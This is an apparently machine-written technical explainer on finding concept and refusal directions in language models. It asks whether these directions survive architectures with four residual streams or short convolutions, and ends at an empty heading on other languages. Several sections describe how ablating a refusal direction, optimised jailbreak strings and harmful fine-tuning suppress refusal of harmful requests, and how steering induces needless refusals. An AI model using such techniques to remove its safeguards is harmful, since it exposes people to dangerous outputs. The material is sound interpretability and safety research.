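# Do concept and refusal directions survive multi-stream residuals and local convolution?

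## What it means for a direction to survive a change of architecture

Large language models compute with long lists of numbers. Researchers have found that many properties of a text, such as its language, its sentiment or whether it asks for something harmful, each correspond to a direction in the space of these lists. They can use a property's direction to measure how strongly the property is present, and can often change what the model does by shifting the numbers along that direction. They developed the methods for finding such directions on the standard transformer, whose layers pass information along a single channel. Several large models released in 2026 replace that channel with four parallel ones, blend each token with its neighbours through short filters, or do both. The directions may not carry over to these models, and even if they do, the old methods may not find them.

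### The single residual stream

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one. These vectors pass through a stack of blocks. Attention blocks bring in information from earlier tokens, and feed-forward blocks work on each token separately. (Many authors count one attention block and one feed-forward block together as a layer.) The numbers the model produces along the way are its activations.

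A block does not replace the vector it receives. It computes an output and adds it on:

x(l+1) = x(l) + F(x(l))

Here x(l) is one token's vector of d numbers before block l, and F is whatever the block computes. The shorthand omits some details, such as the rescaling of the input and the other tokens that attention uses. The running vector x is called the residual stream. In *mHC*, a paper from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025) apply the rule repeatedly to write the vector deep in the network as the early vector plus the sum of everything the blocks in between added. The early vector arrives unmodified through the skip path, which bypasses the blocks.

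This gives researchers an obvious place to look for directions, because "the residual stream after block 14" refers to exactly one vector per token. Anything a researcher adds there also stays in the sum, and so in the input to every later block, unless some block writes something that cancels it.

### Directions, and why refusal became the standard case

A direction is a unit vector v in this d-dimensional space. Its coefficient for a given token is the inner product of v and x, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. Under the linear hypothesis, many concepts have a v whose coefficient is high when the concept is present and low when it is absent. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) lists earlier work that found such vectors for truth, humour, sentiment, language and topic. Some of these vectors can also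 be used for steering, which means adding a multiple of v to the activations while the model runs to shift the output towards the concept.

The best-known direction for steering a model is the one for refusal, the tendency of a chat model to decline harmful requests. Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open chat models from five families, with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and subtracted the average harmless activation from the average harmful one, at every layer and at several token positions. They kept the resulting vector that had the best effect on a separate validation set. Adding it at a single layer made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the physical benefits of yoga, saying that yoga can be dangerous. Conversely, subtracting each activation's component along the vector,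 which is called directional ablation, lowered refusal rates on a set of 100 harmful requests.

This probably became the reference case partly because refusals contain stock phrases, so a script can count them, though imperfectly, as the same paper reports. The effect also ran both ways and held across model families. It matters for safety because it suggests that much of a chat model's caution depends on something geometrically simple.

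In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 sets of prompts, ranging from hate speech to questions too incomplete to answer. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular, and several pairs came close to 0. Yet steering along any of them produced nearly the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and wrongly refusing harmless ones, though the style of the refusal differed. Because many vectors can affect the same behaviour, a model with a new architecture could yield a refusal vector that points well away from the expected one and works just as well. A low cosine between the two vectors is therefore weak evidence that anything has been lost.

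### Several coupled streams

With one residual stream, every block reads the same vector, so a feature written early competes with everything written after it. Alibaba's *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) gives this as a motive for widening the stream. The most influential way to widen it is hyper-connections (HC), which Zhu and colleagues introduced in 2024. HC gives each token n vectors instead of one, where n is usually four. The blocks keep their original width d, and a learned read map, write map and mixer connect them to the wider state.

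```
ONE STREAM
  x ──────────────── skip path ────────────────► (+) ──► new x
  x ──────────────► block ─────────────────────►  ↑

FOUR STREAMS
  4 vectors ─────────── mixer ─────────────────► (+) ──► new 4 vectors
  4 vectors ── read map ──► 1 vector ──► block
                            ──► write map ─────►  ↑
```

The read map blends the four vectors into the single vector that the block takes in. The write map distributes the block's output over the four streams in learned proportions. The mixer sits on the skip path and recombines the streams, so the early state no longer passes through unchanged. Dozens of mixers multiply together over the depth of a network, which caused trouble in training. In a 27-billion-parameter model, Xie and colleagues measured amplification along the skip path that peaked at about 3,000, where a plain residual stream would give 1. To fix this, they introduced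 manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC), which force the mixer's entries to be non-negative and its rows and columns each to sum to one. Such a mixer can redistribute a signal among the streams but cannot amplify it.

In a model with four residual streams, "the residual stream after block 14" refers to four vectors, so anyone looking for a direction has to make a choice that a single-stream model doesn't require. They could use one stream, the average of all four, their concatenation, or the mixture that the next block receives as input. These options are not guaranteed to give the same direction.

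### Short filters over neighbouring tokens

The other change concerns how information moves between tokens. In a standard transformer only attention does that. A local convolution adds a second, very short-range route by giving each token a weighted share of the few tokens before it:

```
tokens:            the      old      stone     bridge
                    │        │         │         │
weights:           w3       w2        w1        w0
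                    └────────┴────┬────┴─────────┘
                                  ▼
                     filtered vector for "bridge"
```

Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, studied local convolutions with a window of four tokens, which he called Canon layers. He inserted them before attention, inside attention, before the feed-forward network and inside it. Some architectures were designed with a similar filter. Mamba2, a state-space model that passes information from token to token through a recurrent state instead of attention, contains a short convolution that Allen-Zhu treats as a partial Canon layer. When he removed it, Mamba2's performance fell to the level of a much simpler linear-attention model.

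After a filter of this kind, the vector for "bridge" contains some of the vector for "stone", so a measurement at one token partly measures its neighbours, and a push applied at one token before the filter also affects the next few. How much this matters depends on where the filter sits. If it is inside a layer, the residual stream outside the layer still follows the plain addition rule, and a researcher can read the stream exactly as before, though the layer will respond somewhat differently to a push.

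### Models that have made the change

Released models use these designs, according to their developers' documents. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes mHC in both models of the series, V4-Pro with 1.6 trillion parameters and V4-Flash with 284 billion. The model card for Tencent's 770-billion-parameter *Hy4 Preview* lists four residual streams and "identity Hyper-Connections". The name suggests a mixer fixed at the identity, which passes each stream along unmixed. The Qwen team's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has four streams, which the team calls branches, and no mixer. Its Gated Residual design reads the branches through a gate that sets a separate weight for every entry of every branch. The model also has short convolutions inside recurrent layers called Gated DeltaNet. These make up 36 of its 48 layers, and the rest use attention, according to *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026), a paper on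 adapting open models.

| Model | Residual state per token | What happens on the skip path | Short convolutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 4 × 7,168 | learned, constrained mixer | none reported |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 4 × 4,096 | learned, constrained mixer | none reported |
| Hy4-preview | 4 × 6,144 | identity mixing | none reported |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 4 × 2,560 | no mixer; branches only accumulate | inside 36 of 48 layers |
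| Hybrids with Mamba2 layers | depends on the model | depends on the model | inside each Mamba2 layer |

The widths for the two DeepSeek models come from an explainer by Sebastian Raschka. He adds that the model copies each token's embedding into all four streams at the start, and that a separate learned step merges them into one vector after the last block. He also describes a successor, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, which keeps four streams but computes each block's read weights one block early. For the Qwen model, *FlashNext-RL* (2026), a paper on training it efficiently, gives the size of the whole residual state as 10,240 numbers, four times the hidden size. Zhang and colleagues (2026) help explain why these models all use four streams. In *xHC*, they found that expanding mHC beyond four streams brought diminishing gains while overhead rose rapidly.

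Developers have reached different conclusions about the mixer. When Xie and colleagues switched on the three maps of HC one after another, starting with the mixer, it accounted for 0.022 of the total 0.027 improvement in loss. The Qwen team instead added the mixer last, on models of 25 billion parameters, and found no significant gain once the read and write were sufficiently flexible. Their mixer-free design ended at a loss of 1.590, against 1.594 for mHC. The two results are compatible, since a component can reduce loss a lot when added first and little when added last. But the resulting architectures treat an added direction quite differently. In Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a vector placed in one branch stays in that branch to the end of the network, while in DeepSeek-V4 the mixers can spread it over all four. A result from one multi-stream model therefore need not hold for another. The Qwen model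 also combines multi-stream residuals with local convolution, so if a direction failed there, one could not tell from that model alone which change was responsible.

### Four things that "survive" can mean

Someone who reports that a direction survived the move to a new architecture might be making any of four claims.

1. *Readability.* The concept is still linearly readable: some vector in the new model's activations separates prompts with the property from prompts without it.
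2. *Control.* The direction found in the new model still controls behaviour when a researcher adds it or ablates it.
3. *Transfer.* The old model's direction works in the new model, either directly or after a fitted map (a transport map) has carried it from one space to the other.
4. *Recipe.* The old procedure, applied at the old place, still finds a direction that works.

Readability is the easiest of these to establish, including by accident. The usual score is the AUROC, the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. It is informative only on prompts that weren't used to find the vector. With 256 training prompts and a state of 10,240 numbers, some vector will almost always separate the training prompts perfectly, even if the labels are random.

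A direction that can be read from a model also does not necessarily control its behaviour. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises work from 2025 in which another team extracted a harmfulness direction at the instruction and a separate refusal direction just after it. Under jailbreaks, which are prompts built to get around a model's safeguards, a model could still represent a request as harmful even when the refusal did not appear. Conversely, a vector that causes refusals does not necessarily represent harm. In experiments by Joad and colleagues, a vector derived from questions that were merely incomplete also increased refusals of harmful requests.

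Transfer is the most demanding claim, and a failure there is the hardest to interpret. Separately trained models have no common coordinate system, even if their architectures are identical, so there is little reason to expect a raw vector to work in both. Multiple streams add a mismatch of shape, since a direction of 4,096 numbers does not fit a state of 4 × 4,096 until someone decides which streams should receive it. The recipe claim, by contrast, is mostly about tools. It matters a great deal to someone with working code and a new model to audit, but its failure may show only that the code was applied to the wrong part of the model.

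A direction can encode a concept without affecting the model's output. Suppose a model has two streams, and after block 10 the second stream has a coefficient of 3 along some vector v for French text and 0 for English text, while the first stream is the same for both. Suppose also that the streams never mix, and that every later block and the final output step read the first stream with weight 1 and the second with weight 0.

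A linear probe on the full state now sorts French from English without error, so the concept is readable. But add 5v to the second stream, where the probe found it, and the next block receives

1 × (first stream) + 0 × (second stream + 5v) = first stream,

which is what it would have received anyway. The output does not change, and control fails. The old recipe fails as well. A script written for a single stream, which takes the first vector it is handed, compares the French and English averages in the first stream and gets a difference of zero.

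Two of the four claims failed because of where the researcher measured and intervened, so the model may still have a usable direction for French. The blocks compute in the same d-dimensional space whichever stream their input came from, and v might steer the model well if added to the first stream.

Real read weights are seldom exactly zero, so a real failure would more likely be partial, but it is plausible. *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the read weights in DeepSeek-V4-Flash and found that a typical block draws on about two of its four streams, and that the streams with the largest weights change with depth. In the first half of the network, stream 0 or stream 1 (counting from 0) had the largest read weight at 32 of the 44 blocks; in the second half, stream 2 or stream 3 had it at 36 of 42. A script that always reads and steers stream 0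 would therefore often be using a heavily weighted stream early in the network, but mostly a lightly weighted one later.

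## Finding a direction and checking that it controls behaviour

If a search finds no direction in a new model, the model may lack one, or the researcher may have looked in the wrong place. Telling which requires knowing what each step of the search does. Researchers designed these steps for ordinary transformers, where they are easiest to follow.

### The standard procedure

Finding a direction for a concept such as sentiment starts with two sets of prompts that differ in sentiment and in as little else as possible. "The film was wonderful from start to finish" and "The film was dreadful from start to finish" make a good pair because they have the same topic, length and grammar. Subtracting one activation from the other cancels whatever the pair shares (*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, 2026). The sets can be small. Joad and colleagues used 32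 prompts per class.

The next choice is which token to read. A token's vector contains information only about that token and the ones before it, so at "film" the two sentences still have identical activations. Most researchers read near the end, where attention can bring in information from the whole prompt. In a chat model, a template adds a few fixed tokens after the user's text to close the user's turn and open the model's. Arditi and colleagues searched only these template tokens. Since they are the same in every prompt, any difference between their vectors must come from the text before them. The last token gave the best vector in 9 of the 13 models. In both Llama-3 models, the best vector came from the fifth token from the end, and Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues read Llama-3.1-8B at the same position in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026).

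The researcher then runs the model on every prompt, records x(l) at the chosen position for each layer l, and takes the difference of means:

r(l) = (average of x(l) over positive prompts) − (average of x(l) over negative prompts)

v(l) = r(l) / ‖r(l)‖

The unit vector v is the direction. The length ‖r‖ is also worth keeping because it measures the distance between the two averages, and therefore how large a push would move a typical negative example to the positive side.

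This gives one candidate per layer and position. Choosing among them requires prompts that were not used to compute the averages. A good candidate makes the model's text more positive when added on held-out neutral prompts, and does not change unrelated behaviour. Arditi and colleagues, working on refusal, used 32 held-out prompts per class. They rejected any candidate whose ablation changed the model's next-word probabilities on harmless prompts by a KL divergence of more than 0.1. (KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and is 0 when they are identical.) They also rejected all candidates from the last fifth of the layers, where a vector may only promote or suppress particular words, such as the "I" that opens many refusals. The layers they selected ranged from about a quarter to about three quarters of the way through the model, so there is no standard depth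 to reuse in a new architecture.

Two interventions then test whether the model uses the direction. Steering adds it, usually at the layer it came from, with α setting the strength:

x′ = x + αv

Directional ablation subtracts the component along it, so that v · x′ = 0:

x′ = x − (v · x) v

Adding the direction tests whether it is enough to cause the behaviour, and ablating it tests whether the behaviour depends on it. Ablating at a single layer can mislead, because a later block may write the removed component back.

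Both tests need a control, since a large push in any direction disturbs a model. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses a random unit vector and a vector from a classifier trained on shuffled labels. Both controls match the real intervention in layer, generation step, sign and size.

### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose a model's activations have only two entries, x₁ and x₂, and the model has read four film reviews. Making a review positive instead of negative adds (2, 0) to its activations, and making it long instead of short adds (3, 3).

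| Review | x | v · x | x + r | x after ablating v | x₁ − x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative, short | (1, 1) | 1 | (3, 1) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| Negative, long | (4, 4) | 4 | (6, 4) | (0, 4) | 0 |
| Positive, short | (3, 1) | 3 | (5, 1) | (0, 1) | 2 |
| Positive, long | (6, 4) | 6 | (8, 4) | (0, 4) | 2 |

The positive average is (4.5, 2.5) and the negative average is (2.5, 2.5), so r = (2, 0), ‖r‖ = 2 and v = (1, 0). Adding r moves each negative review exactly onto the positive review of the same length. Ablating v turns both short reviews into (0, 1) and both long ones into (0, 4), so later parts of the model cannot distinguish positive reviews from negative ones.

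Adding r to a review that was already positive moves it to (5, 1) or (8, 4), further out than anything in the data. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) calls this a major limitation of steering by addition, because r is added regardless of how much of the behaviour is already present. Ablation has a similar flaw because it sets the first entry to 0, although no real review scored below 1. An affine version of ablation sets the entry to a reference value instead.

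### Answer pairs, probes and optimised vectors

Contrastive activation addition (CAA) replaces the two classes of prompts with pairs of answers. Each item is one question with two possible completions, of which only one shows the behaviour. For sentiment, the question might be "How was the film?", with "(A) Wonderful" and "(B) Dreadful" as options. The researcher runs the model once with each answer appended, reads both activations at the answer, and averages the differences over all N items:

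r = (1/N) Σ (x⁺ − x⁻)

Algebraically this is still a difference of means, because the average of the differences equals the difference of the averages. But the activations come from an answer already given, whereas in the earlier method they came from a request the model was about to answer. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) used hundreds of varied pairs to reduce noise, and added the vector at every token after the prompt. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) applied the method to Llama 2 at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, computing a vector at every layer and trying each layer in turn. However, it added the vector at all token positions, including those in the prompt, so two results labelled CAA may describe different interventions.

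The question format can also limit what the vector does. Arditi and colleagues report that the earlier CAA work on refusal found a vector that changed multiple-choice answers but not longer free text. Measurements by Epifantsev and colleagues may help explain this. In Llama-3.1-8B, hazardous questions that the model usually refused had a cosine of 0.11 to 0.12 with the refusal direction when open-ended, but only about 0.035 in multiple-choice form, close to the 0.03 of harmless text. The pattern was much weaker and noisier in Qwen3-8B. If a multiple-choice prompt hardly activates the refusal direction, pairs of multiple-choice answers are poorly suited to finding it.

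A linear probe is a trained classifier. The usual kind, logistic regression, predicts

P(positive) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · x + b)))

and training adjusts w and b until the predictions fit the labels, normally with a penalty that keeps w small. The normalised w then serves as the direction.

One can also find v without using activations, by optimising it with gradient descent so that the model produces some target text when v is added. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) uses such a vector as a control. If steering fails with a difference of means but works with an optimised vector, the problem was how the first vector was constructed. If both fail, it may be impossible to produce the behaviour by adding a vector at that place.

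### Why the best classifier need not be the best lever

In the toy model, v is a mediocre classifier. The long negative review scores 4 on v · x, while the short positive one scores 3. v ranks three of the four positive-negative pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 0.75. The difference x₁ − x₂ does better, because length changes both entries equally and the subtraction cancels it. The difference is 0 for both negative reviews and 2 for both positive ones. A probe trained on these reviews would learn this direction, (1, −1)/√2, and reach an AUROC of 1.

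However, (1, −1) is worse as a push. Adding it to the short negative review gives (2, 0), whose probe score of 2 matches the positive reviews. But (2, 0) is (3, 1) − ⅓ × (3, 3), which the toy model would assign to a positive review shorter than any of the short ones, so the push has changed length as well as sentiment. A good direction for reading sentiment gives a score that doesn't depend on length, while a good direction for pushing changes sentiment without changing length. The same vector can do both only if length moves activations at right angles to sentiment.

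More generally, if both classes have the same covariance matrix Σ (which describes how activations vary within a class), the standard result for normally distributed data is that the best linear classifier is

w ∝ Σ⁻¹ r

The inverse tilts w away from directions in which activations vary a lot for unrelated reasons. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) identifies this as a weakness of logistic regression. In its experiments on true and false statements, difference-of-means probes were about as accurate as trained ones, and their directions influenced the model's output more.

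In high dimensions, a probe can also put large weight on a direction that is causally inert, meaning that swapping the coordinate along it between two inputs hardly changes the output. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) calls this "dead weight". Probes trained without a penalty are especially prone to it. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Nguyen, Cox and colleagues, 2026), there were more dimensions than training examples, and every probe reached a training AUROC of 1.00. The same kind of probe scored between 0.61 and 0.70 on new questions from GPQA, a multiple-choice benchmark.

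A direction that a probe can read may not control behaviour. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) ablated a direction for giving in to the user in each of three models. Ablating the directions with probe scores of 0.632 and 0.710 had no effect on behaviour, while ablating the one with a score of 0.778 reduced the rate at which the model changed its answer by 4.8 percentage points. The 0.632 direction had passed a significance test against shuffled labels, so it carried information that the model apparently didn't use.

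Nguyen and colleagues found no such ordering. They planted hints in exam questions and steered three models towards mentioning the hint in their written reasoning. Across four types of hint on GPQA, the size of the steering effect was unrelated to the probe's AUROC in all three models. The test was weak because it covered only four types of hint and a narrow range of scores, so it doesn't contradict the capitulation result. But it gives little support for choosing a layer by its probe score alone, as they had done. How they built the steering vector also mattered little. In the largest model, Gemma-3 12B, four constructions each raised the share of answers that mentioned the hint by 24 to 28 percentage points on MMLU.

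*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (Bosco and Srinivasan, 2026) gives a clearer example of a direction that detects a concept without controlling behaviour. Their trained detector identified harm well, but amplifying its direction did not control refusal. The difference-of-means direction did control refusal, provided they estimated it from a block's output before it was added to the residual stream.

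Other diagnostics look more directly at what steering needs. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) starts from the observation that the model's output step C is roughly linear, so that

C(x + d) ≈ C(x) + C(d)

and the effect of adding d depends on C(d). In tests on 24 families of concepts, steering was stronger where the output step could already read the concept at that layer. Some concepts were present in the activations but out of line with the output, and steering them worked only at late layers. This is a little awkward, because those are the layers where a vector may succeed merely by promoting certain words. A late-layer success therefore calls for an extra check that the text has changed in meaning and not just in vocabulary.

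Another check, which needs no steering, is to compare the activation difference from each pair with the average difference. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that the more closely the individual differences match the average, the better steering works on every measure it used. Where they match poorly, a single constant vector is probably a poor description of the behaviour, and a failure to steer with it would be weak evidence about the architecture.

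### The refusal result and its limits

The paper by Arditi and colleagues remains the founding result because one vector per model passed both causal tests in all 13 models, but the strength of the effect varied. As a quick measure on held-out prompts, they used the log-odds that the model's next word is one that typically starts a refusal, where 0 means even odds. Adding the vector on harmless prompts gave an average of 7.7 for Llama-3 8B but only 0.13 for Llama-3 70B, just above the zero threshold they required it to exceed.

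They also measured cosine similarity with the direction without intervening on the model. In Qwen 1.8B, the similarity was high for harmful requests and stayed high when a random string of text was added. Adding a string optimised to defeat refusal lowered it to about the level of harmless requests. The similarity thus tracked the model's behaviour even though the request had not changed. This experiment covered one model and one such optimised string.

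They describe the work as an existence proof, not a study of how best to extract the direction. They say that it may not hold for larger or proprietary models, and that every measure of text coherence they used is flawed. They also leave open what the direction means, which could be "harm" or "danger" as easily as refusal. The choice of prompts contributes to this ambiguity. They contrasted harmful with harmless requests, and for validation and testing dropped requests on which the model did not behave as expected. Epifantsev and colleagues instead contrasted prompts that the model had refused with prompts that it had not. Both groups call the result a refusal direction, but the two contrasts could give different vectors when a model refuses harmless requests or complies with harmful ones.

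### One direction, several, or a cone

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, disputed that refusal has only one direction. They used gradient descent to search for vectors that pass both causal tests while leaving the answers to harmless requests intact. They then looked for whole regions of such vectors, in the form of a cone:

{ λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λ ≥ 0 and not all of them zero }

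Here b₁ to bₙ are perpendicular unit vectors. Requiring the λ to be non-negative rules out combinations in which one vector counteracts another. They found cones of up to five dimensions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, and tested each cone by sampling 256 vectors from it. As the number of dimensions grew, more of the sampled vectors had little effect, and in smaller models this began at fewer dimensions.

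A cone of this kind does not by itself show that a model has several refusal mechanisms. Suppose the later layers respond only to g · x, for some unit vector g. Adding any vector with a positive inner product with g then raises refusal, and half of all directions meet that condition. Five perpendicular vectors could each have a cosine of 1/√5, or about 0.45, with g, and adding any combination in the cone between them would raise refusal. Ablation is more informative because, if the activation lies along g, ablating one of the five vectors lowers g · x by only a fifth. Strong effects from single ablations are therefore harder to explain with one linear readout.

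Even perpendicular vectors can interact, though. Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal vector perpendicular to the difference of means, but ablating either one weakened the other in later layers. They therefore introduced a stricter criterion, representational independence, which requires that ablating one direction leave the cosine between the activations and the other direction unchanged at every layer. Several directions approximately met this criterion and still affected refusal far more than random vectors did, though each new one tended to have less effect than the last. Ablating several together had a larger effect than ablating one, as expected if they are separate mechanisms.

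This is good evidence against a single mechanism, but, as they partly acknowledge, all the searches aimed at the same target texts, which came from interventions with the original difference-of-means vector. The searches therefore depended on the original direction, even though the new directions they found are independent in the model's activations.

Joad and colleagues' experiments on three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters suggest different conclusions for addition and ablation. They tested each vector on 200 prompts, half of which called for a refusal, chosen so that the unsteered model handled exactly half correctly. Strongly adding any of the 11 vectors made Gemma-2-9B wrongly refuse 93 to 100 per cent of the harmless prompts, while its overall accuracy stayed near 50 per cent. The model became more likely to refuse but no better at telling which requests it should refuse, which fits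 a single shared control. But ablating the vector derived from safety refusals left refusal rates of roughly 0.3 to 0.5 on requests that were incomplete or beyond the model's abilities, so these refusals must also depend on something else.

They looked for an explanation with sparse autoencoders, which break an activation into a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. A small core of features recurred across all 11 types of refusal, while many others were specific to one type or style. *SOM Directions are Better than One* (2025) likewise concludes that refusal forms a manifold of related directions.

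The claim that a single direction can be enough to control refusal has held up well, but the claims that only one such direction exists and that all refusals depend on it have not. In a new architecture, one working vector is therefore enough to show that a direction can control refusal. If a search with a particular set of prompts finds no such vector, one may still exist.

### How the procedure goes wrong

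The most common fault is probably in the prompts. Arditi and colleagues took their harmful and harmless requests from different datasets, and the harmless set includes grammar exercises and a request for a Memorial Day speech. A difference of means captures whatever separates the two sets, including sentence form and vocabulary. The resulting vector can score very well on held-out prompts from the same sources, because they contain the same accidental differences. Epifantsev and colleagues cite other work in which classifiers meant to detect whether a model was being evaluated mostly tracked the format of the prompt.

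Training a second classifier on surface features alone can expose this fault. If it does nearly as well as the probe, the probe may have learned nothing deeper. Bosco and Srinivasan filled hand-written sentence templates with harmful and harmless actions of equal length. On these prompts, a surface-only classifier had an AUROC of 0.54, close to chance, while their harm probe reached 0.99, so the probe must have used more than those surface features.

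Another mistake is to steer too strongly. Activations lie in a limited range, and Wollschläger and colleagues note that a model's output degenerates if a vector is scaled up without limit. The text starts to repeat itself or stops making sense. No strength is safe for every model. Joad and colleagues steered with unit vectors and used α = 100 for Gemma-2-9B but α = 2.5 for Llama-3-8B. Reusing one model's strength on another could easily make a working direction seem to do nothing or to ruin the output. It makes more sense to express α relative to the typical length of the activations, or to ‖r‖, and to report results over a range of strengths, along with the share of outputs that remain coherent.

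Milder damage is easier to miss, because it can look like an effect. Nguyen and colleagues guard against this by counting changes both ways. If n₊ of n answers gain the behaviour under steering and n₋ lose it, they report

(n₊ − n₋) / n

In several of their tests, steering produced many gains but about as many losses, which suggests a general disturbance more than movement towards the concept. A separate judge also checked for degenerate reasoning, which rose by 2 to 3 percentage points on average under steering.

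The last fault is in the scoring. A script that counts stock phrases such as "I cannot" records everything else as compliance, including gibberish. When an intervention makes the text break down, adding a refusal direction therefore seems not to work, while ablating one seems strikingly successful.

A script that looks for refusal phrases can also misclassify fluent text. In one example from Arditi and colleagues, a model asked for irrefutable evidence that the Earth is flat explained why it is round. The answer contains no refusal phrase, so it counts as compliance, though it is harmless and doesn't provide what the prompt asked for. In another, the model opened with a refusal and then answered anyway. Arditi and colleagues therefore added a second score from a classifier trained to detect harmful content. This helps with fluent answers, but the classifier's verdict on incoherent text may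 be arbitrary, so incoherent outputs need their own category. People should also check a sample by hand. When Bosco and Srinivasan had two raters do this, the raters agreed with the automated judge 94.8 per cent of the time.

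## How much directions vary among standard transformers

Suppose a refusal direction from a model with four residual streams has a cosine of 0.5 with the direction from an ordinary transformer. Interpreting that number requires knowing how much the directions from two ordinary transformers would differ. Directions already shift with the prompts, fine-tuning, language and model size, so a researcher has to distinguish any effect of architecture from these other effects.

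### The same model with other prompts

Even two samples of prompts from the same source give slightly different directions, because each average contains sampling error. Take two estimates from separate samples with N prompts per class, and let τ be the variance of the activations within a class, summed over all d entries. In high dimensions the cosine between the two estimates is roughly

cos ≈ 1 / (1 + 2τ / (N‖r‖²))

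If τ were 10 times ‖r‖², the cosine would be about 0.62 with 32 prompts per class, 0.86 with 128 and 0.96 with 512. A researcher can measure this disagreement, the noise floor, by splitting the prompts in half and computing a direction from each half. The cosine between two random directions averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√d. Nguyen and colleagues give a standard deviation of 0.016 to 0.020 for the three models in their study of hints in exam questions, so even a cosine of 0.1 is well above chance.

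Changing the kind of prompt moves the direction further. Nguyen and colleagues used four kinds of hint: a professor's opinion, a block of metadata, a note about the grading and an unethical insider tip. They first built one direction per hint from template answers and compared them at a single middle layer. The average cosine was 0.88 in both Gemma-3 4B and Gemma-3 12B, and 0.71 in Qwen-3.5 9B. (Qwen-3.5 may not use standard attention in every layer, so the Gemma figures are the safer baseline.)

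They also built directions from the models' own answers, taking each from the layer where a probe had scored best. These agreed much less. In Gemma-3 12B, three of the four had cosines of 0.49 to 0.82 with one another, but the grading direction had cosines of −0.13 to −0.20 with the rest. In Gemma-3 4B, one pair had a cosine of −0.84. The layers for the 12B model ranged from 7 to 41, so some of the disagreement may come from comparing different depths. Noisier data may also contribute, and shared wording in the templates may have made the first set of directions look more alike than they should. Whatever the cause, two researchers studying the same concept in the same model could report a cosine of 0.9 or one below zero, so they would need to agree on the layer and the construction method before attributing a difference to architecture.

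### Base, chat and fine-tuned versions

A chat model starts as a base model, which has only learned to continue text. Developers then post-train it to follow instructions and decline harmful ones. Because post-training starts from the base model's weights, the two versions largely share a coordinate system, so the cosine similarity between their directions is meaningful.

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li et al., 2025) compared base and post-trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and also tested refusal in small Qwen and Gemma models. The direction separating true from false statements was very similar in the two versions, and the direction from either version worked as an intervention in the other. The refusal directions had little similarity. The post-trained model's refusal direction worked in the base model, but the base model's did not work well in the post-trained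 model.

Post-training left much of the models' organisation intact. The same team swapped activations between true and false statements to find where a model stores facts, and recorded the layers and tokens at which a swap changed the answer. The resulting maps for the base and chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B had a correlation of at least 0.98 on all seven datasets.

Arditi and colleagues had already found that a chat model's refusal direction also separates harmful from harmless prompts in its base model. This doesn't contradict the result above, because a vector can separate two sets of prompts without being the difference between their averages. Plausibly, the base model already represents harm, mixed in with much else that distinguishes the two sets of prompts, and post-training ties one component of this to refusing. Refusal also differs from truthfulness here, so a baseline measured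 on one concept can't stand in for a baseline on another.

Refusal directions also vary with the post-training method. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, fine-tuned the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B in three ways: on example answers, on example answers preceded by written reasoning, and on pairs of better and worse answers (ORPO). They computed refusal directions at every layer from the same 256 pairs of prompts. In all three models, each version's direction had diverged from those of the base model and the other two versions. The version trained on reasoning was always the outlier. The directions of the other two were closer to each other, but even in Gemma-2-9B their cosine similarity fell from 0.8 to 0.72 through the late layers.

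The strength of the signal across layers also changed with training. In Llama, the difference of means, relative to the activations, peaked at layers 22 to 27 after training on plain answers or pairs. After training on reasoning, it rose gradually through the network with no sharp peak. Qwen3-8B behaved similarly. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem attribute these shifts to the training objective, but the ORPO versions were also trained on a different selection of prompts.

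Further training can also damage refusal, and then the geometry shifts along with the behaviour. Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, followed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct while fine-tuning it on a few harmful examples. They described refusal by k perpendicular unit vectors, collected as the columns of a matrix B₀ before fine-tuning and Bₜ at a later checkpoint, and measured

drift = 1 − (1/k) ‖B₀ᵀBₜ‖*

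The starred norm is the sum of the matrix's singular values. For a single vector, drift is 1 minus the absolute cosine. They also measured the share of a harmful prompt's activation h that lay in the original subspace, ‖B₀ᵀh‖ / ‖h‖. During fine-tuning, drift rose steadily, this share fell, and the model complied with more harmful requests.

The two measures distinguish changes that are easy to confuse. A falling share means that harmful prompts activate the old directions less strongly, while rising drift means that newly extracted directions differ from the old ones. A model with high drift could still refuse well, so a direction extracted before fine-tuning (or before a change of architecture) can fail only because nobody has re-estimated it. Because this training pushed directly against refusal, it probably had a larger effect than fine-tuning on harmless material would.

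### Other languages

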